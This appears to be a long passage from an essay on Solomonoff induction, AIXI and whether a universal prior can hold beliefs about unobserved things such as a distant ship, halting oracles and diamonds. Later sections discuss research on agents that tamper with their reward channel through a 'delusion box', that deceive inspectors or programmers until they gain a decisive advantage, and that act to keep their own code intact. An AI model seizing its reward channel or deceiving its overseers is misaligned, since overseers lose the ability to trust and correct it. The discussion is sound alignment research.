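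In the ship example, this assigns a probability to each way a colonist's state could continue beyond the horizon, starting from the moment contact ends. Ordinary life on board is presumably one of the more compressible continuations. The ship does not need a crew, because a self state need not be conscious. One of Müller's examples is planet Earth, or at least a shell around sea level, divided into cubes a billionth of a metre wide and encoded as a string.

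But these are the chances of what comes next for anyone in that state, so someone on Earth can't use them to work out whether the ship beyond the horizon still exists with such a person aboard. In the simplest version of the theory, every finite string is a self state, including strings that encode the crews of ships nobody ever built. If the ship blew up without warning an hour after contact ended, the formula would give the colonist the same chances as before. Müller similarly concludes that shutting down a computer simulation does not in general end the experience of its inhabitants.

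McQueen doubts that the replacement is well defined, because it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. If selves exist in addition to the states and move between them, your friend might make an improbable move while you keep talking to whatever remains. If selves are only bundles of states, something has to tie each bundle together. Physical continuity usually does this, but states outside space and time lack it. Müller replies that his theory needs no selves. He compares it with ordinary quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean.

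The theorems are also limited to a preliminary model in which a state only gains bits, as Sienicki (2024, revised August 2026) stresses in *Algorithmic Idealism I*. People forget things, and Müller himself regards a version with forgetting as an open problem.

### Reading beliefs off the programs

Yudkowsky's own answer to the positivist is that including the ship does not make a hypothesis less probable. His example is a photon sent into the void between superclusters. Solomonoff induction penalizes a hypothesis for the length of its code, not for the memory it uses, so a universe with a billion more galaxies is no less probable if the same equations describe them. A photon that disappears once nobody can reach it requires an extra law, which takes more code. He separates the "implied invisible", which follows from laws that observations support, from the "additional invisible", such as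 a speck of dust that the photon hit on its way out, if we have no reason to suppose it did.

He grants that our priors "don't directly talk about the photon". We assign probability to the laws, and the photon's survival follows from them. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes this as a two-step process, in which Solomonoff induction supplies the general laws and we then use them to reason about photons.

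M alone isn't enough to weigh the laws, because it contains only the sum for A and B. We have to go back to the individual programs and treat their weights as degrees of belief, which gives the ship its probability of 0.999. But like the odds against Bigfoot, this figure depends on the reference machine, and in this case nobody can ever look to check.

The figure also compares survival with only one alternative. A program ten bits longer than A could instead turn the ship to stone, double its size, or send it home by a route that takes for ever. If there were 1,024 such programs of 110 bits each, their total weight would equal A's, and the probability that the ship carries on as physics predicts would fall to one half. Yudkowsky advises leaving additional invisibles at their prior probability, and doubts that they are worth tracking. This seems sensible for any one of them, but it does not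 show that they are improbable together.

To get from the laws to the ship, we also need a map from the states of a running program to statements about the world. For the statement "the ship persists", let f(p) be 1 if the ship persists in program p and 0 if it does not. Then, counting only programs whose output begins with the observed string x,

P(ship persists | x) = (total weight of programs with f(p) = 1) / (total weight of all programs).

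This is a valid probability once somebody has supplied f, but nothing in a program's memory is labeled "ship". The ship may be a pattern in a wave function in one program and a list of particle positions in another, and finding such objects inside a learned model is itself a hard problem. Other programs may print the right bits without simulating a ship. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that a program needs only enough information to compute the next observation, so it need not include the bits that specify the positions of planets in Andromeda that nobody has observed. It isn't clear what f should be for a program like that.

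The map f also covers only one statement. To cover everything people have expectations about, we would need such a map for every statement in some language, which is close to what the original commenter said was missing.

Even with such a map, the method suits physical facts better than the other cases. Two people could agree about every neuron in the friend's simulated brain and still disagree about whether she feels a headache. They would be disagreeing about f, and the weights of the programs would not settle that. Arithmetic poses a different problem because its laws are the same in every program. For "there are infinitely many twin primes", f is either always 1 or always 0, so the formula gives a probability of 1 or 0, even though a mathematician who does not know the answer might reasonably say 0.9.

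### Predicting an assertion and believing it

People talk about distant ships, and what they say does enter the stream. M assigns a probability to a physicist saying that the ship still exists, and the elicitation training relies on events of this kind. So M can perhaps express expectations about unobserved things as forecasts of what people will say.

Suppose we ask a physicist how likely it is that the ship's engines still work fifty years after contact ended. After long training on her answers, the device gives a probability of 0.99 to her saying "0.7". The 0.99 is the probability of a piece of text, and her 0.7, which is about the engines, appears in the device's forecast only as something she is likely to say. Another participant in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread similarly remarked that AIXI can predict what a human would predict without agreeing with it.

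The two kinds of probability also follow different rules. Her probabilities that the engines work and that they do not should add up to one, but M's probabilities that she will assert each claim may not, because she might refuse to answer, or say one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday. If her employer pays her to reassure the families of the crew, M may assign a probability near one to her calling the engines sound, and an equally high probability to a colleague calling them scrap. Their answers then correct M's forecasts of the speakers.

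A defender of M could point out that the physicist is in the same position. Once contact has ended, nothing that happens to the ship affects her either, and she has exactly the same thoughts in program A as in program B. If her belief is about the ship because of how she uses the word "ship" in conversation and in her decisions, then a device that used the word in all the same ways would seem to have the same belief.

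This argument is fair for the simulated physicist, if one of the programs simulates her in enough detail, but it does not apply to the device as a whole. The physicist might vote to send a second ship after the colonists because she thinks they are alive. An agent like AIXI could forecast her vote perfectly and still give the colonists no weight in its own choices, since its goal depends only on its own stream. Its designer could add a rule that the agent must give every statement whatever probability the physicist would give it. The agent would then have a probability for the ship, but it would come from the added rule, which fails wherever she has no opinion or contradicts herself.

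## Can a universal prior recognise an uncomputable device, and does it matter?

People can also hold expectations beyond a universal prior's range about a device they can test every day, unlike the spaceship, which is out of reach. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some laws of physics are not computable. The aliens claim that they can build black boxes that work as halting oracles. Anyone can enter a program, at most one an hour, and the box answers whether that program ever stops. The aliens give away one box and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but they let nobody open them.

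Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the claim. Many people are ready to spend their savings on boxes for their families. The AI in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its designers gave it a universal prior, so it assigns probability zero to halting oracles and announces that the sample must have answered every question correctly by chance.

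Dai concludes that the universal prior does not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, because people would stop rejecting the aliens' claim if the evidence were strong enough. He adds that a prior built on a stronger kind of machine would have the same problem, since anyone using it would reject claims about still stronger devices whatever the evidence.

### Why the oracle is missing from the mixture

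Suppose the scientists number all possible programs and ask the box about them in order. The correct answers form an endless sequence of bits, and no program prints that sequence, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The hypothesis "the box is always right" gives the sequence probability one. No member of the mixture does the same, because we could use such a member to compute the sequence.

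Every finite record of answers still has a positive probability, since some program prints it. As the record of correct answers grows, its probability under M shrinks towards zero. The zero in Dai's story is therefore correct as M's probability that the box will answer the whole endless list correctly. M assigns no probability, not even zero, to the claim that the box would also be right about questions nobody asks it.

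A fake box need not rely on pure chance, though. Consider every program of at most 1,000 bits that eventually stops, and let T be the running time of the slowest. A fake box could run each program for T steps and answer "never stops" if the program was still running. It would be right about every program of up to 1,000 bits. Its code needs only some fixed instructions and the slowest program, which it can run to find T. If the instructions take 200 bits, the whole code takes at most 1,200 bits.

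Hourly questions for a century come to about 877,000. If none concerns a program longer than 1,000 bits, and if the questions reach the agent as inputs, M loses at most 1,200 bits on all the answers together, while a coin-flipper would lose 877,000. M then favours the fake over pure chance by a factor of more than 2^875,000, and the AI ought to have announced that the aliens were selling a very fast ordinary computer. Many people would suspect the same. They might give up the suspicion sooner than the AI would, because T is too large for any computer they could imagine, while M weights programs only by the length of their code, regardless of how long they run.

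If someone asks about a longer program that stops only after T steps, the real box answers correctly, which rules out that fake. M then shifts its weight to fakes with a larger T. A person who has watched one fake after another fail may conclude that the box is a true oracle, but M does not include that hypothesis. It is also not obvious how people could justify that conclusion. Dai later pointed to a discussion on a foundations of mathematics mailing list about how anyone might recognise a halting oracle.

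*Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007) notes the irony that most theories that restrict an AI to computable models are themselves uncomputable. If the AI in the story had exact values of M, it could solve the halting problem, and would itself be proof that devices that can solve it exist.

### Trusting the box without believing in it

Yudkowsky replies that, by the dominance bound, M predicts the box about as well as any computable person does, and predicts the rest of the world about as well as any such person who uses the box's answers. Sterkenburg distinguishes two aims for a universal predictor. The first is to be reliable in every computable world, and the second is to do as well as any computable predictor in whatever world it is in. He compares the second to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, in which Reichenbach claimed only that induction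 succeeds wherever success is possible. The first aim doesn't apply to a world with a halting oracle, because that world isn't computable, but the second still does.

Suppose the scientists run each program themselves where they can, and record a 1 when the result agrees with the box. If the box is a genuine oracle, every record is a 1. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not apply to M's predictions here, because the stream also contains the box's answers and has no computable source.

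Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) prove in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that if a computable rule determines some of the bits in a stream, M's forecasts of those bits approach certainty, however disorderly the other bits are. Their example is a stream in which every second bit repeats the one before it, a pattern that they say any child would quickly learn. The result holds for Solomonoff's rescaled forecasts, and they show that without the rescaling M can fail even on the repeated bits.

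So M assigns a probability very close to 1 to the next check agreeing with the box. An agent rewarded for correct answers about programs would buy the box. The AI in Dai's story refuses because it must decide whether the aliens' claim is true, and it cannot represent the possibility that such a claim is true.

In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Dai answered that a person can make a better numerical prediction of the form "this black box is a halting oracle", while granting that this is technically not a prediction of sensory experience. People act on such claims. Suppose a mathematician asks the box whether a program that searches for an odd perfect number ever halts, and the box outputs "no". If she believes the box is an oracle, she can conclude that no such number exists and start working on what follows from that. M predicts that nobody will ever see the program print one, which is a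 weaker conclusion. But the difference would cause her trouble only if it changed something she observed, and so far nothing in the example suggests that it could.

### A sequence that contradicts every guess

Dai tried to show that M can lose even when only observations count. In the first of his two games from 2009, each player guesses the next bit in each round and scores a point if correct. The opponent has a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that can carry out uncomputable calculations, and uses it to simulate M. Whenever M gives 0 the higher probability, the opponent sends a 1, and otherwise it sends a 0. This is Putnam's construction applied to M instead of a computable predictor.

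M never scores. A rival program that always guesses 0 scores whenever M guesses 1. Dai thought it intuitively clear that M guesses 1 infinitely often, and the proof is short. If M guessed 0 in every round after some point, the opponent would send only 1s from then on. The stream would then be computable, so M would eventually guess 1, which contradicts the assumption.

The dominance bound also shows that the stream must contain about as many 0s as 1s in the long run, so "always 0" is right about half the time. M gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so its log-loss over n rounds is at least n bits. If 60 per cent of the first n bits were 0s, a predictor that always gave 0 a probability of 0.6 would lose only about 0.971 bits per round. By the dominance bound, M could lose at most a fixed number of bits more in total. For large n, M's loss would then be less than n bits,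 which is impossible. The same argument works for any share other than one half.

Yudkowsky's tiger example was his answer to this game, with log-loss as the measure. If the fair coin has a five-bit code, as on the toy machine, the scores after a million rounds are roughly these:

| Predictor | Correct guesses | Log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | Between 1,000,000 and 1,000,005 |
| Fair coin | About 500,000, if it guesses at random | 1,000,000 |
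| Always 0, with probability 0.9 | About 500,000 | About 1,737,000 |

The program that beats M by half a million correct guesses has a much higher log-loss than M. M can give its guess a probability above 0.51 in at most 171 rounds, because each such round adds at least 0.029 bits to M's excess log-loss over the fair coin, and that excess is never more than five bits. If every bet carried even a small fee, someone betting on M's probabilities would soon stop.

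Dai objected that errors count too, and quoted a proof of Hutter's. That proof assumes a computable source, so its guarantee for M does not apply here. If someone must make a choice every time and every error is equally bad, log-loss is the wrong measure of what M loses.

Yudkowsky also objects that the opponent is both hostile and strictly more intelligent than the player, the kind of assumption that leads people to use randomised algorithms. A player who could toss a coin out of the opponent's sight would be right half the time. The game also does not show that "always 0" is a better predictor than M in general. An opponent who wanted to beat "always 0" would send 1s, and M would quickly learn to predict them. Yudkowsky asked whether there was a more natural case.

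### Betting on busy beavers

Dai's second game has no opponent. The stream consists of the numbers BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each written as that many 1s followed by a 0. In every round the player bets on 0 or on 1. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whichever bit arrives. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is a 0 and nothing if it is a 1.

Program size is usually measured by the number of states in a two-symbol Turing machine, which gives BB(1) = 1, BB(2) = 6 and BB(4) = 107. The first three 0s therefore arrive in rounds 2, 9 and 117. Anyone who knows these values should bet on 0 in those rounds and collect three units. The next run of 1s has length BB(8), which is greater than a power tower of fifteen 10s.

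From then on, a person who knows the rule always bets on 1. Dai compares this with betting on 0 throughout a run of BB(2^(n+1)) rounds, which would win one unit at the end, while betting on 1 over the same run would win BB(2^(n+1))/2^100. But a more tempting alternative is to bet on 0 in only a few well-chosen rounds.

This doesn't work either, because BB(2^(n+1)) takes too many bits to describe. We now measure program size in bits. The slowest halting program of 2^n bits describes BB(2^n), since we can run it and count its steps. If b further bits were enough to get from there to BB(2^(n+1)), we could write a program of roughly 2^n + b bits that calculated BB(2^(n+1)) and counted up to it. This program would run longer than any halting program of 2^(n+1) bits, so it would need at least about 2^(n+1) bits itself. Therefore b is at least about 2^n.

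Suppose a computable strategy correctly predicts the 0 on its m-th attempt in the run. The strategy, the history and m together describe BB(2^(n+1)), so m must take about 2^n bits to write down. With n = 8, that means around 2^256 attempts. Each failed attempt gives up 2^(−100) units, so the player gives up about 2^156 units to win one. Apart from possible gains in the early runs, no computable strategy beats betting on 1, as Dai claimed.

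M bets that the next bit is 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). After a run ends, every remaining program has already reproduced the whole history, so Dai calls the complexity of that history "sunk". A program needs only a few extra bits to put the next 0 after twice as many 1s as last time, so M may give that 0 a probability of, say, 2^(−30) and bet on it. Dai's other examples of run lengths include twice the last run plus one, and three times its square plus four. The actual run is far longer than any of these, so M loses all these bets.

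The losses are small. Dai's criterion is that M bets on 0 in rounds that a program of under 100 bits can pick out from the history. There are fewer than 2^100 such programs, so M makes fewer than 2^100 losing bets per run. Each forgoes 2^(−100) units, so M gives up less than one unit in total, out of the BB(2^(n+1))/2^100 that the person earns. Nobody could play long enough to notice the loss. At a billion rounds a second, 2^60 rounds take about 36 years, and an agent that wrongly bet on 0 in all of them would forgo 2^(−40) units, about a trillionth of a unit.

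### Does the predictor go on losing?

Dai concludes that M does infinitely worse than the person, which requires M to keep losing run after run. His argument treats each run as a fresh start. But M's data also include the earlier runs, none of which stopped at twice the length of the one before. That is a computable regularity, so the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues applies to it directly. M's probability for a 0 at the doubled length must tend to zero as the runs accumulate, so after some run it stays below 2^(−100) and M stops making that bet.

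The reason is that a program that follows the true sequence for n runs and then breaks off at the doubled length has to specify n. M's probability for a 0 in that round is at least 2^(−K(n)−c), where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n and c is a fixed overhead. K(n) eventually exceeds any limit as n grows, but it rises very slowly. If c is 30, M still makes the losing bet in every one of the first trillion runs, because numbers of that size take only about 50 bits to describe. So Dai is right for any number of runs that could matter to anyone, although M eventually stops making this bet.

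The 2011 proof relies on a privately communicated result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of it and gave their own proof, which also provides a rate. If a program of k bits can check whether a stream has obeyed the rule so far, the squares of M's errors on the bits fixed by the rule add up to at most a constant times k^4 · 2^(2k), so only finitely many errors can exceed 2^(−100). For some rules, the unsquared errors add up to infinity, though very slowly. The theorem guarantees that M stops in Dai's game because the threshold there is fixed. If the payment for betting on 1 shrank from run to run, the theorem would no longer guarantee this.

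One rule can cover all of Dai's examples. It forbids a 0 in any round i that a program of under 100 bits can pick out from the history within 2^i steps. The busy beaver sequence obeys this rule from some run onwards, so M makes only finitely many losing bets of this kind. The rule does not cover rounds that have short descriptions but take much more than 2^i steps to calculate, and no computable time limit would cover them all. So these theorems do not settle whether M's total loss is finite, and Dai's argument does not show that it is infinite.

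Dai expected a different objection, that the losing bets become too rare as the runs get longer. He suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with a slower-growing sequence, in which S(n+1) is the smallest integer that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier terms. Taken literally, this definition can remove the advantage of betting on 1. Fewer than 2^101 programs have 100 bits or fewer, so S(n+1) is at most 2^101, and always betting on 1 earns at most about two units per run. It may earn much less than one, while always betting on 0 earns exactly one. Raising the threshold from 100 bits to 200 restores the advantage of betting on 1, but M would still learn to avoid any round picked out by a fixed computable rule.

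The person is also told the rule, while M is not. Someone who saw only runs of 1, 6 and 107 might think of busy beavers, but many other rules fit three numbers. Dai granted that explaining how a person could come to believe in the rule without being told is a deep problem, similar to telling a halting oracle from an impostor. But he answered that M's defenders had promised it would keep up with every computable agent, including one with privileged information, so a single counterexample is enough. For payoffs in uncomputable environments, the first game already provides one.

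### Reasoning with probabilities nobody can compute

Dai draws a further lesson from the game that doesn't depend on how much M loses. The person's beliefs about the stream amount to a probability distribution that gives each correct bit probability one. No program computes this distribution, so it is not in the mixture. The person can't compute it either, and doesn't know whether the bit in some distant round is 0 or 1. But the person can still decide how to bet, because they can prove that betting on 1 throughout has a higher expected payoff than betting on 0.

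If one jar holds as many coins as another plus one more, anyone can pick the better jar without counting. The same reasoning applies to Dai's example, in which a person gives a 0 the probability 1/BB(100) and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), which is greater than one because the busy beaver function always increases. The person should therefore prefer the bet to a certain payment of one unit, even without knowing either number.

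This example alone does not escape the dominance bound, since some program does print BB(100). It only makes the constant large.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure at first what Dai meant, and took him to be suggesting that an agent might use inconsistent probabilities. Abram Demski, another participant in the thread, suggested calling them incompletely specified instead, since the agent's logic can prove only some facts about them. He found it hard to see how they would lead to action when no specific utility is known. Dai answered that an agent can choose between two actions without knowing their expected utilities if it can prove which is greater. If asked for a probability, the agent can write down an expression such as 1/BB(100). Dai thinks it is fair to call that expression the agent's belief, since the agent also reasons with it.

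Dai admits that this account covers only some decisions, because there will usually be other pairs of choices for which the agent can prove neither inequality. He says that deciding between them would take a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he did not have. He noticed a similar idea in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai would have a machine also look for likely improvements that it has not proved, as people do.

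The winning strategy in the game, "always bet on 1", is a trivial program. An agent needs the uncomputable distribution only to see in advance that this strategy is best. It could also discover the strategy by recording what different strategies would have earned. After a few long runs, "always bet on 1" would be far ahead of "always bet on 0". An agent like AIXI does not choose this way, but an agent that did would need no beliefs about busy beavers.

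### Are there natural examples?

The second game partly meets Yudkowsky's request for a natural case, since nobody designs the stream to defeat the player. But it is still hard to call natural, because the stream is uncomputable by construction and M's losses come from a payment chosen so that probabilities near 2^(−100) affect the decision. Yudkowsky generally thought that outside such "devilish" environments, a guarantee of accurate beliefs should usually carry over to decisions. These games give little reason to doubt this for any bets a person is likely to face.

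*Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* looks for natural examples in science instead. It argues that an AI ought to be able to build models that are definable but not computable, because physicists and mathematicians do so all the time, which makes it a basic human faculty. This is fairly persuasive as evidence about human thinking, but less so as evidence that M would lose anything. When physicists test such a model, they calculate a number and compare it with a measurement, and if a program can do the calculation, the mixture already contains its forecast.

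In the remaining cases, people care whether the model is true as well as whether its forecasts are. Yudkowsky later granted part of Dai's point here. He found it potentially convincing that, in a world with uncomputable processes, an agent that reasoned in a logical language could make better decisions than one that used Solomonoff's prior, though not better predictions of sensory experience. He added the condition that the agent's goals refer to models of the world written in that language.

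## What goes wrong when an agent's goals concern things it does not observe?

Many ordinary goals meet Yudkowsky's condition because they refer to things in the world. Someone who wants there to be more diamonds would not be satisfied by a screen displaying a large number. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use diamonds as a test case because the goal is concrete and an atomic structure is enough to define it.

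A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A utility function over percepts scores what the agent has received, so it might count the diamonds that a camera shows. A utility function over states of the world would count the diamonds themselves, including any the camera never shows.

### Diamonds or glass

Suppose an agent's only sensor is a camera that shows the inside of a vault. The agent can dig, which is certain to add six diamonds to the vault, or buy ten stones from a dealer. In program G the dealer's stones are diamonds, and in program F they are glass that looks exactly like diamond on camera. The two programs give the agent the same percepts whatever it does.

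If the agent buys, G and F predict the same picture of ten stones. "There are ten diamonds" is not an event in AIXI's prior, because the same percept stream occurs with ten diamonds in G and none in F. The claim about the ship was not an event either, but that only left a belief without a probability. Here the agent needs the probability that there are ten diamonds to decide what to do.

| | Dig | Buy |
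|---|---|---|
| Stones on camera | 6 | 10 |
| Diamonds in G | 6 | 10 |
| Diamonds in F | 6 | 0 |
| Expected diamonds if G has twice the weight of F | 6 | 6.67 |
| Expected diamonds if F has twice the weight of G | 6 | 3.33 |

The agent should buy in the first case and dig in the second. But swapping the weights of G and F does not change their sum or any probability in the prior, so the prior does not determine which action leads to more diamonds. An agent that counts stones on camera avoids this problem because it buys regardless of what the stones are made of.

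### The delusion box

The agent in the vault ends up with glass only through bad luck. But if its score depends on the camera image, it could score even higher by hanging a photograph of a thousand diamonds in front of the camera.

Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Every observation passes through this box, which the agent can program to replace any observation with any other. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

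Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the agent's probability that its environment contains such a box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box brings a reward of 1 if the box exists, so this choice is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p · r + (1 − p), even if we generously assume a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The first number is larger when

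p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects an average of 0.9 has to be about 91 per cent sure. Only an agent that already expects the maximum reward has nothing to gain from using it.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. One has a goal that depends only on its observations, and it programs the box to show the goal achieved if that is quicker than actually achieving it. Another gets a point for each correct forecast of its next observation, and may use Solomonoff induction to make the forecasts. Because it is scored only on predicting its own observations, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence, which makes its forecasts nearly perfect but gives it no further information about the world.

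The last agent seeks knowledge, meaning it prefers observations it considered improbable. Ring and Orseau expect it not to use the box consistently, because the world outside is more complex than anything it could program the box to display. This helps only if we want an agent that collects information. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "arguments" rather than proofs.

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple special case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent that only wants to keep its code intact. The box supplies the reward, so the agent needs to deal with the rest of the world only where something threatens its code.

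### When a reward can stand in for a fact

A defender of percept-based goals could reply that the vault agent had a bad reward. If a jeweller inspects the vault and gives the agent one unit of reward for each genuine diamond, G and F are no longer observationally equivalent. G predicts ten units after a purchase and F predicts none, so the universal prior separates them and the agent soon learns which dealers to trust. The jeweller can use tests and training that the agent lacks. Wyeth and Hutter mention a general form of this view, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

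The defence works if the expected reward is close to the expected diamond score for every policy the agent could follow. Suppose both are measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and differ by at most ε for any policy. Then the policy with the highest expected reward has an expected diamond score at most 2ε below the best possible, because the expected reward can be up to ε too high for that policy and up to ε too low for the best one. If ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.1.

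This condition is demanding because it must hold for every policy, including one that bribes the jeweller or one that uses a delusion box. With the delusion box, the reward is 1 and the diamond score may be 0, so ε is 1 and the condition guarantees nothing. A reward can therefore stand in for diamonds if the agent is too weak to deceive the jeweller or reach the channel, or if someone has made both impossible. Soares and Fallenstein do not expect punishing the agent's attempts to take control to solve this problem, because they think it would only give a capable agent an incentive to deceive and placate its programmers until it gained a decisive advantage.

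Some diamonds also can't be inspected at all. The jeweller can reward the agent for putting diamonds on the colony ship, but after contact ends, the reward depends on what the jeweller believes about those diamonds. This may be good enough if the jeweller's beliefs are accurate. But then it is the jeweller who has expectations about unobserved diamonds, and the agent only learns to predict rewards. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) makes a related point against treating rewards as a goal that needs no knowledge of the world. If the environment contains a reward that accurately indicates what an agent should do, that is already a significant fact about the environment.

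### Scoring the hidden states of a model

Hibbard's own proposal keeps the delusion box from being attractive by computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then applies the utility function to the model's hidden states. Since it is unsure what those states are, it takes an average:

u(h) = the sum of P(z | h, q) · u(h, z) over all possible histories z of the hidden states,

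where h is the history of actions and observations and q is the model.

His first example has three hidden variables, each either true or false. The agent observes two of them and scores a point at each step if its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value in 1 per cent of steps. The agent can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it observes.

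While the agent watches the real variables, it can work out the third exactly, because the third always equals the value one of the others had a step earlier. With the box on, it has to rely on old observations. Its guesses soon become only 99 per cent reliable and drift towards 50 per cent as random errors build up, so it leaves the box off. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment this incentive disappears once the agent has an accurate model, since it can then calculate the hidden states without looking.

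A diamond-counting agent of this kind would not use the photograph either. Its own actions are part of the history, so it would know that the thousand diamonds it saw came from the photograph. Ring and Orseau's result is consistent with this, because their goal-seeking agent computes its utility from observations alone.

The method uses the separate weights of G and F, which a prior over percepts lacks. Hibbard's agent adopts the single most probable program as its model. If that program is G, the agent counts ten diamonds after a purchase, whereas an average over both programs could give 6.67.

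The agent must also be able to find diamonds in its model. The designer cannot point to them in advance because the agent has not yet learned the model, so the designer has to supply a specification that will match some structure in it. Hibbard's example is a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", with the person identified by name, address and photographs. The agent may fail if nothing in the model matches the specification, or if several things do. Hibbard grants that such specifications are assumptions about the world, so the approach cannot work in every environment. He expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world, but supports this with two small examples and no general proof.

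### A wider choice of utilities for AIXI

The average that Hibbard's agent takes, u(h), is again a function of the history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter allow AIXI utilities of this form and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity here means that a long enough opening part of a history determines its utility as closely as we like.

They show with an example why they need this condition. An agent may press a button once, and if it presses at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. It receives 0.9 for pressing at step 10 and 0.99 for pressing at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing, so no policy is best.

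A wider choice of utilities also makes the missing probability in a semimeasure affect what the agent should do. In another of their examples, the agent picks 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with successive rewards weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Whenever it picks 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before it receives the reward. If the missing probability means death, always picking 1 is worth 1 and always picking 2 is worth 2/3.

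If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent can instead assume the worst continuation of the stream, a rule that Wyeth and Hutter study. In this example the worst possible reward is 1, so the agent assumes that it will keep receiving at least 1 per step. Always picking 2 is then worth 4/3, which changes the preferred action. A technical advantage of this rule is that if an algorithm can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below, it can also approximate the expected utility from below. But Wyeth and Hutter say that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism.

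Their framework allows a wider range of goals but still defines both goals and beliefs over actions and percepts. It could accommodate a diamond-maximiser if somebody supplied a function that gave the expected number of diamonds for every history. To write that function, the designer would need to choose the weights of G and F and find the diamonds in both programs, so the problem would move from the prior to the utility function.

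### Ontology identification

In this literature, an ontology is the set of states and objects from which a model is built. Soares and Fallenstein define ontology identification as finding a goal's ontology inside a model of the world. The diamond goal refers to atoms, but a learned model may be a Turing machine that simulates quantum physics, in which nothing corresponds simply to an atom. Citing Soares (2015), they argue that we cannot even measure how well an agent pursues such a goal until we can score whole histories of an environment, because a score based on observations favours agents that take control of their observation channel.

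The problem can also arise after an agent has learned a model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so if it then adopts quantum physics, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. AIXI never has one because its goal is defined over percept sequences, and the set of possible sequences stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc still rejects percept-based goals, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and reward is only a proxy for those effects.

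He suggests translating the old utility function into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc looks for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one back. Good maps let either model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of a step to the left in that model, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. A program searched for maps with a small total discrepancy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best result of ten runs matched the ends of the corridor with each other and divided the new middle square about equally between the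 two old inner squares. Under this map, the translated goal assigns utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

The method is ad hoc, as de Blanc says, and too slow for large models. It also cannot always distinguish diamonds from glass, because he requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Suppose that in the new model the same actions lead to the diamond state and the glass state with the same probabilities, and both states lead to the same observations. Swapping the two states then does not change the discrepancy, so the method has no basis for counting one as diamonds and the other as glass. It can distinguish them only if they have different roles in the model, for example if digging always produces diamonds and never glass.

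### Agents inside the world they model

So far, the agent has stood outside its environment and exchanged symbols with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts Alexei, an imaginary agent who is separate from his environment and whom AIXI models well, with Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as the rest of the world. Soares and Fallenstein call Emmy's learning problem "naturalized induction". It requires a prior over worlds that contain the agent, and they did not know how to specify which worlds those are or which of them count as simple.

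Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own behaviour. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is a "universe", which combines an environment with the agent's own policy, so the agent's actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe. Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each would do better by defecting whatever the other did. In classical game theory, both should defect. But an agent that reasons over universes may cooperate, because it takes its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too.

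Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the true distribution if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a "grain of truth". When several such agents interact, they approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because each agent must be able to represent others as complex as itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. They also prove that under a Solomonoff-style prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe of similar agents takes less code to describe.

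This self-prediction makes no difference for the vault. The domain now includes actions as well as percepts, but it still does not include the stones. If G and F give the same probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, the agent cannot learn which of them is true by observing its own actions.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

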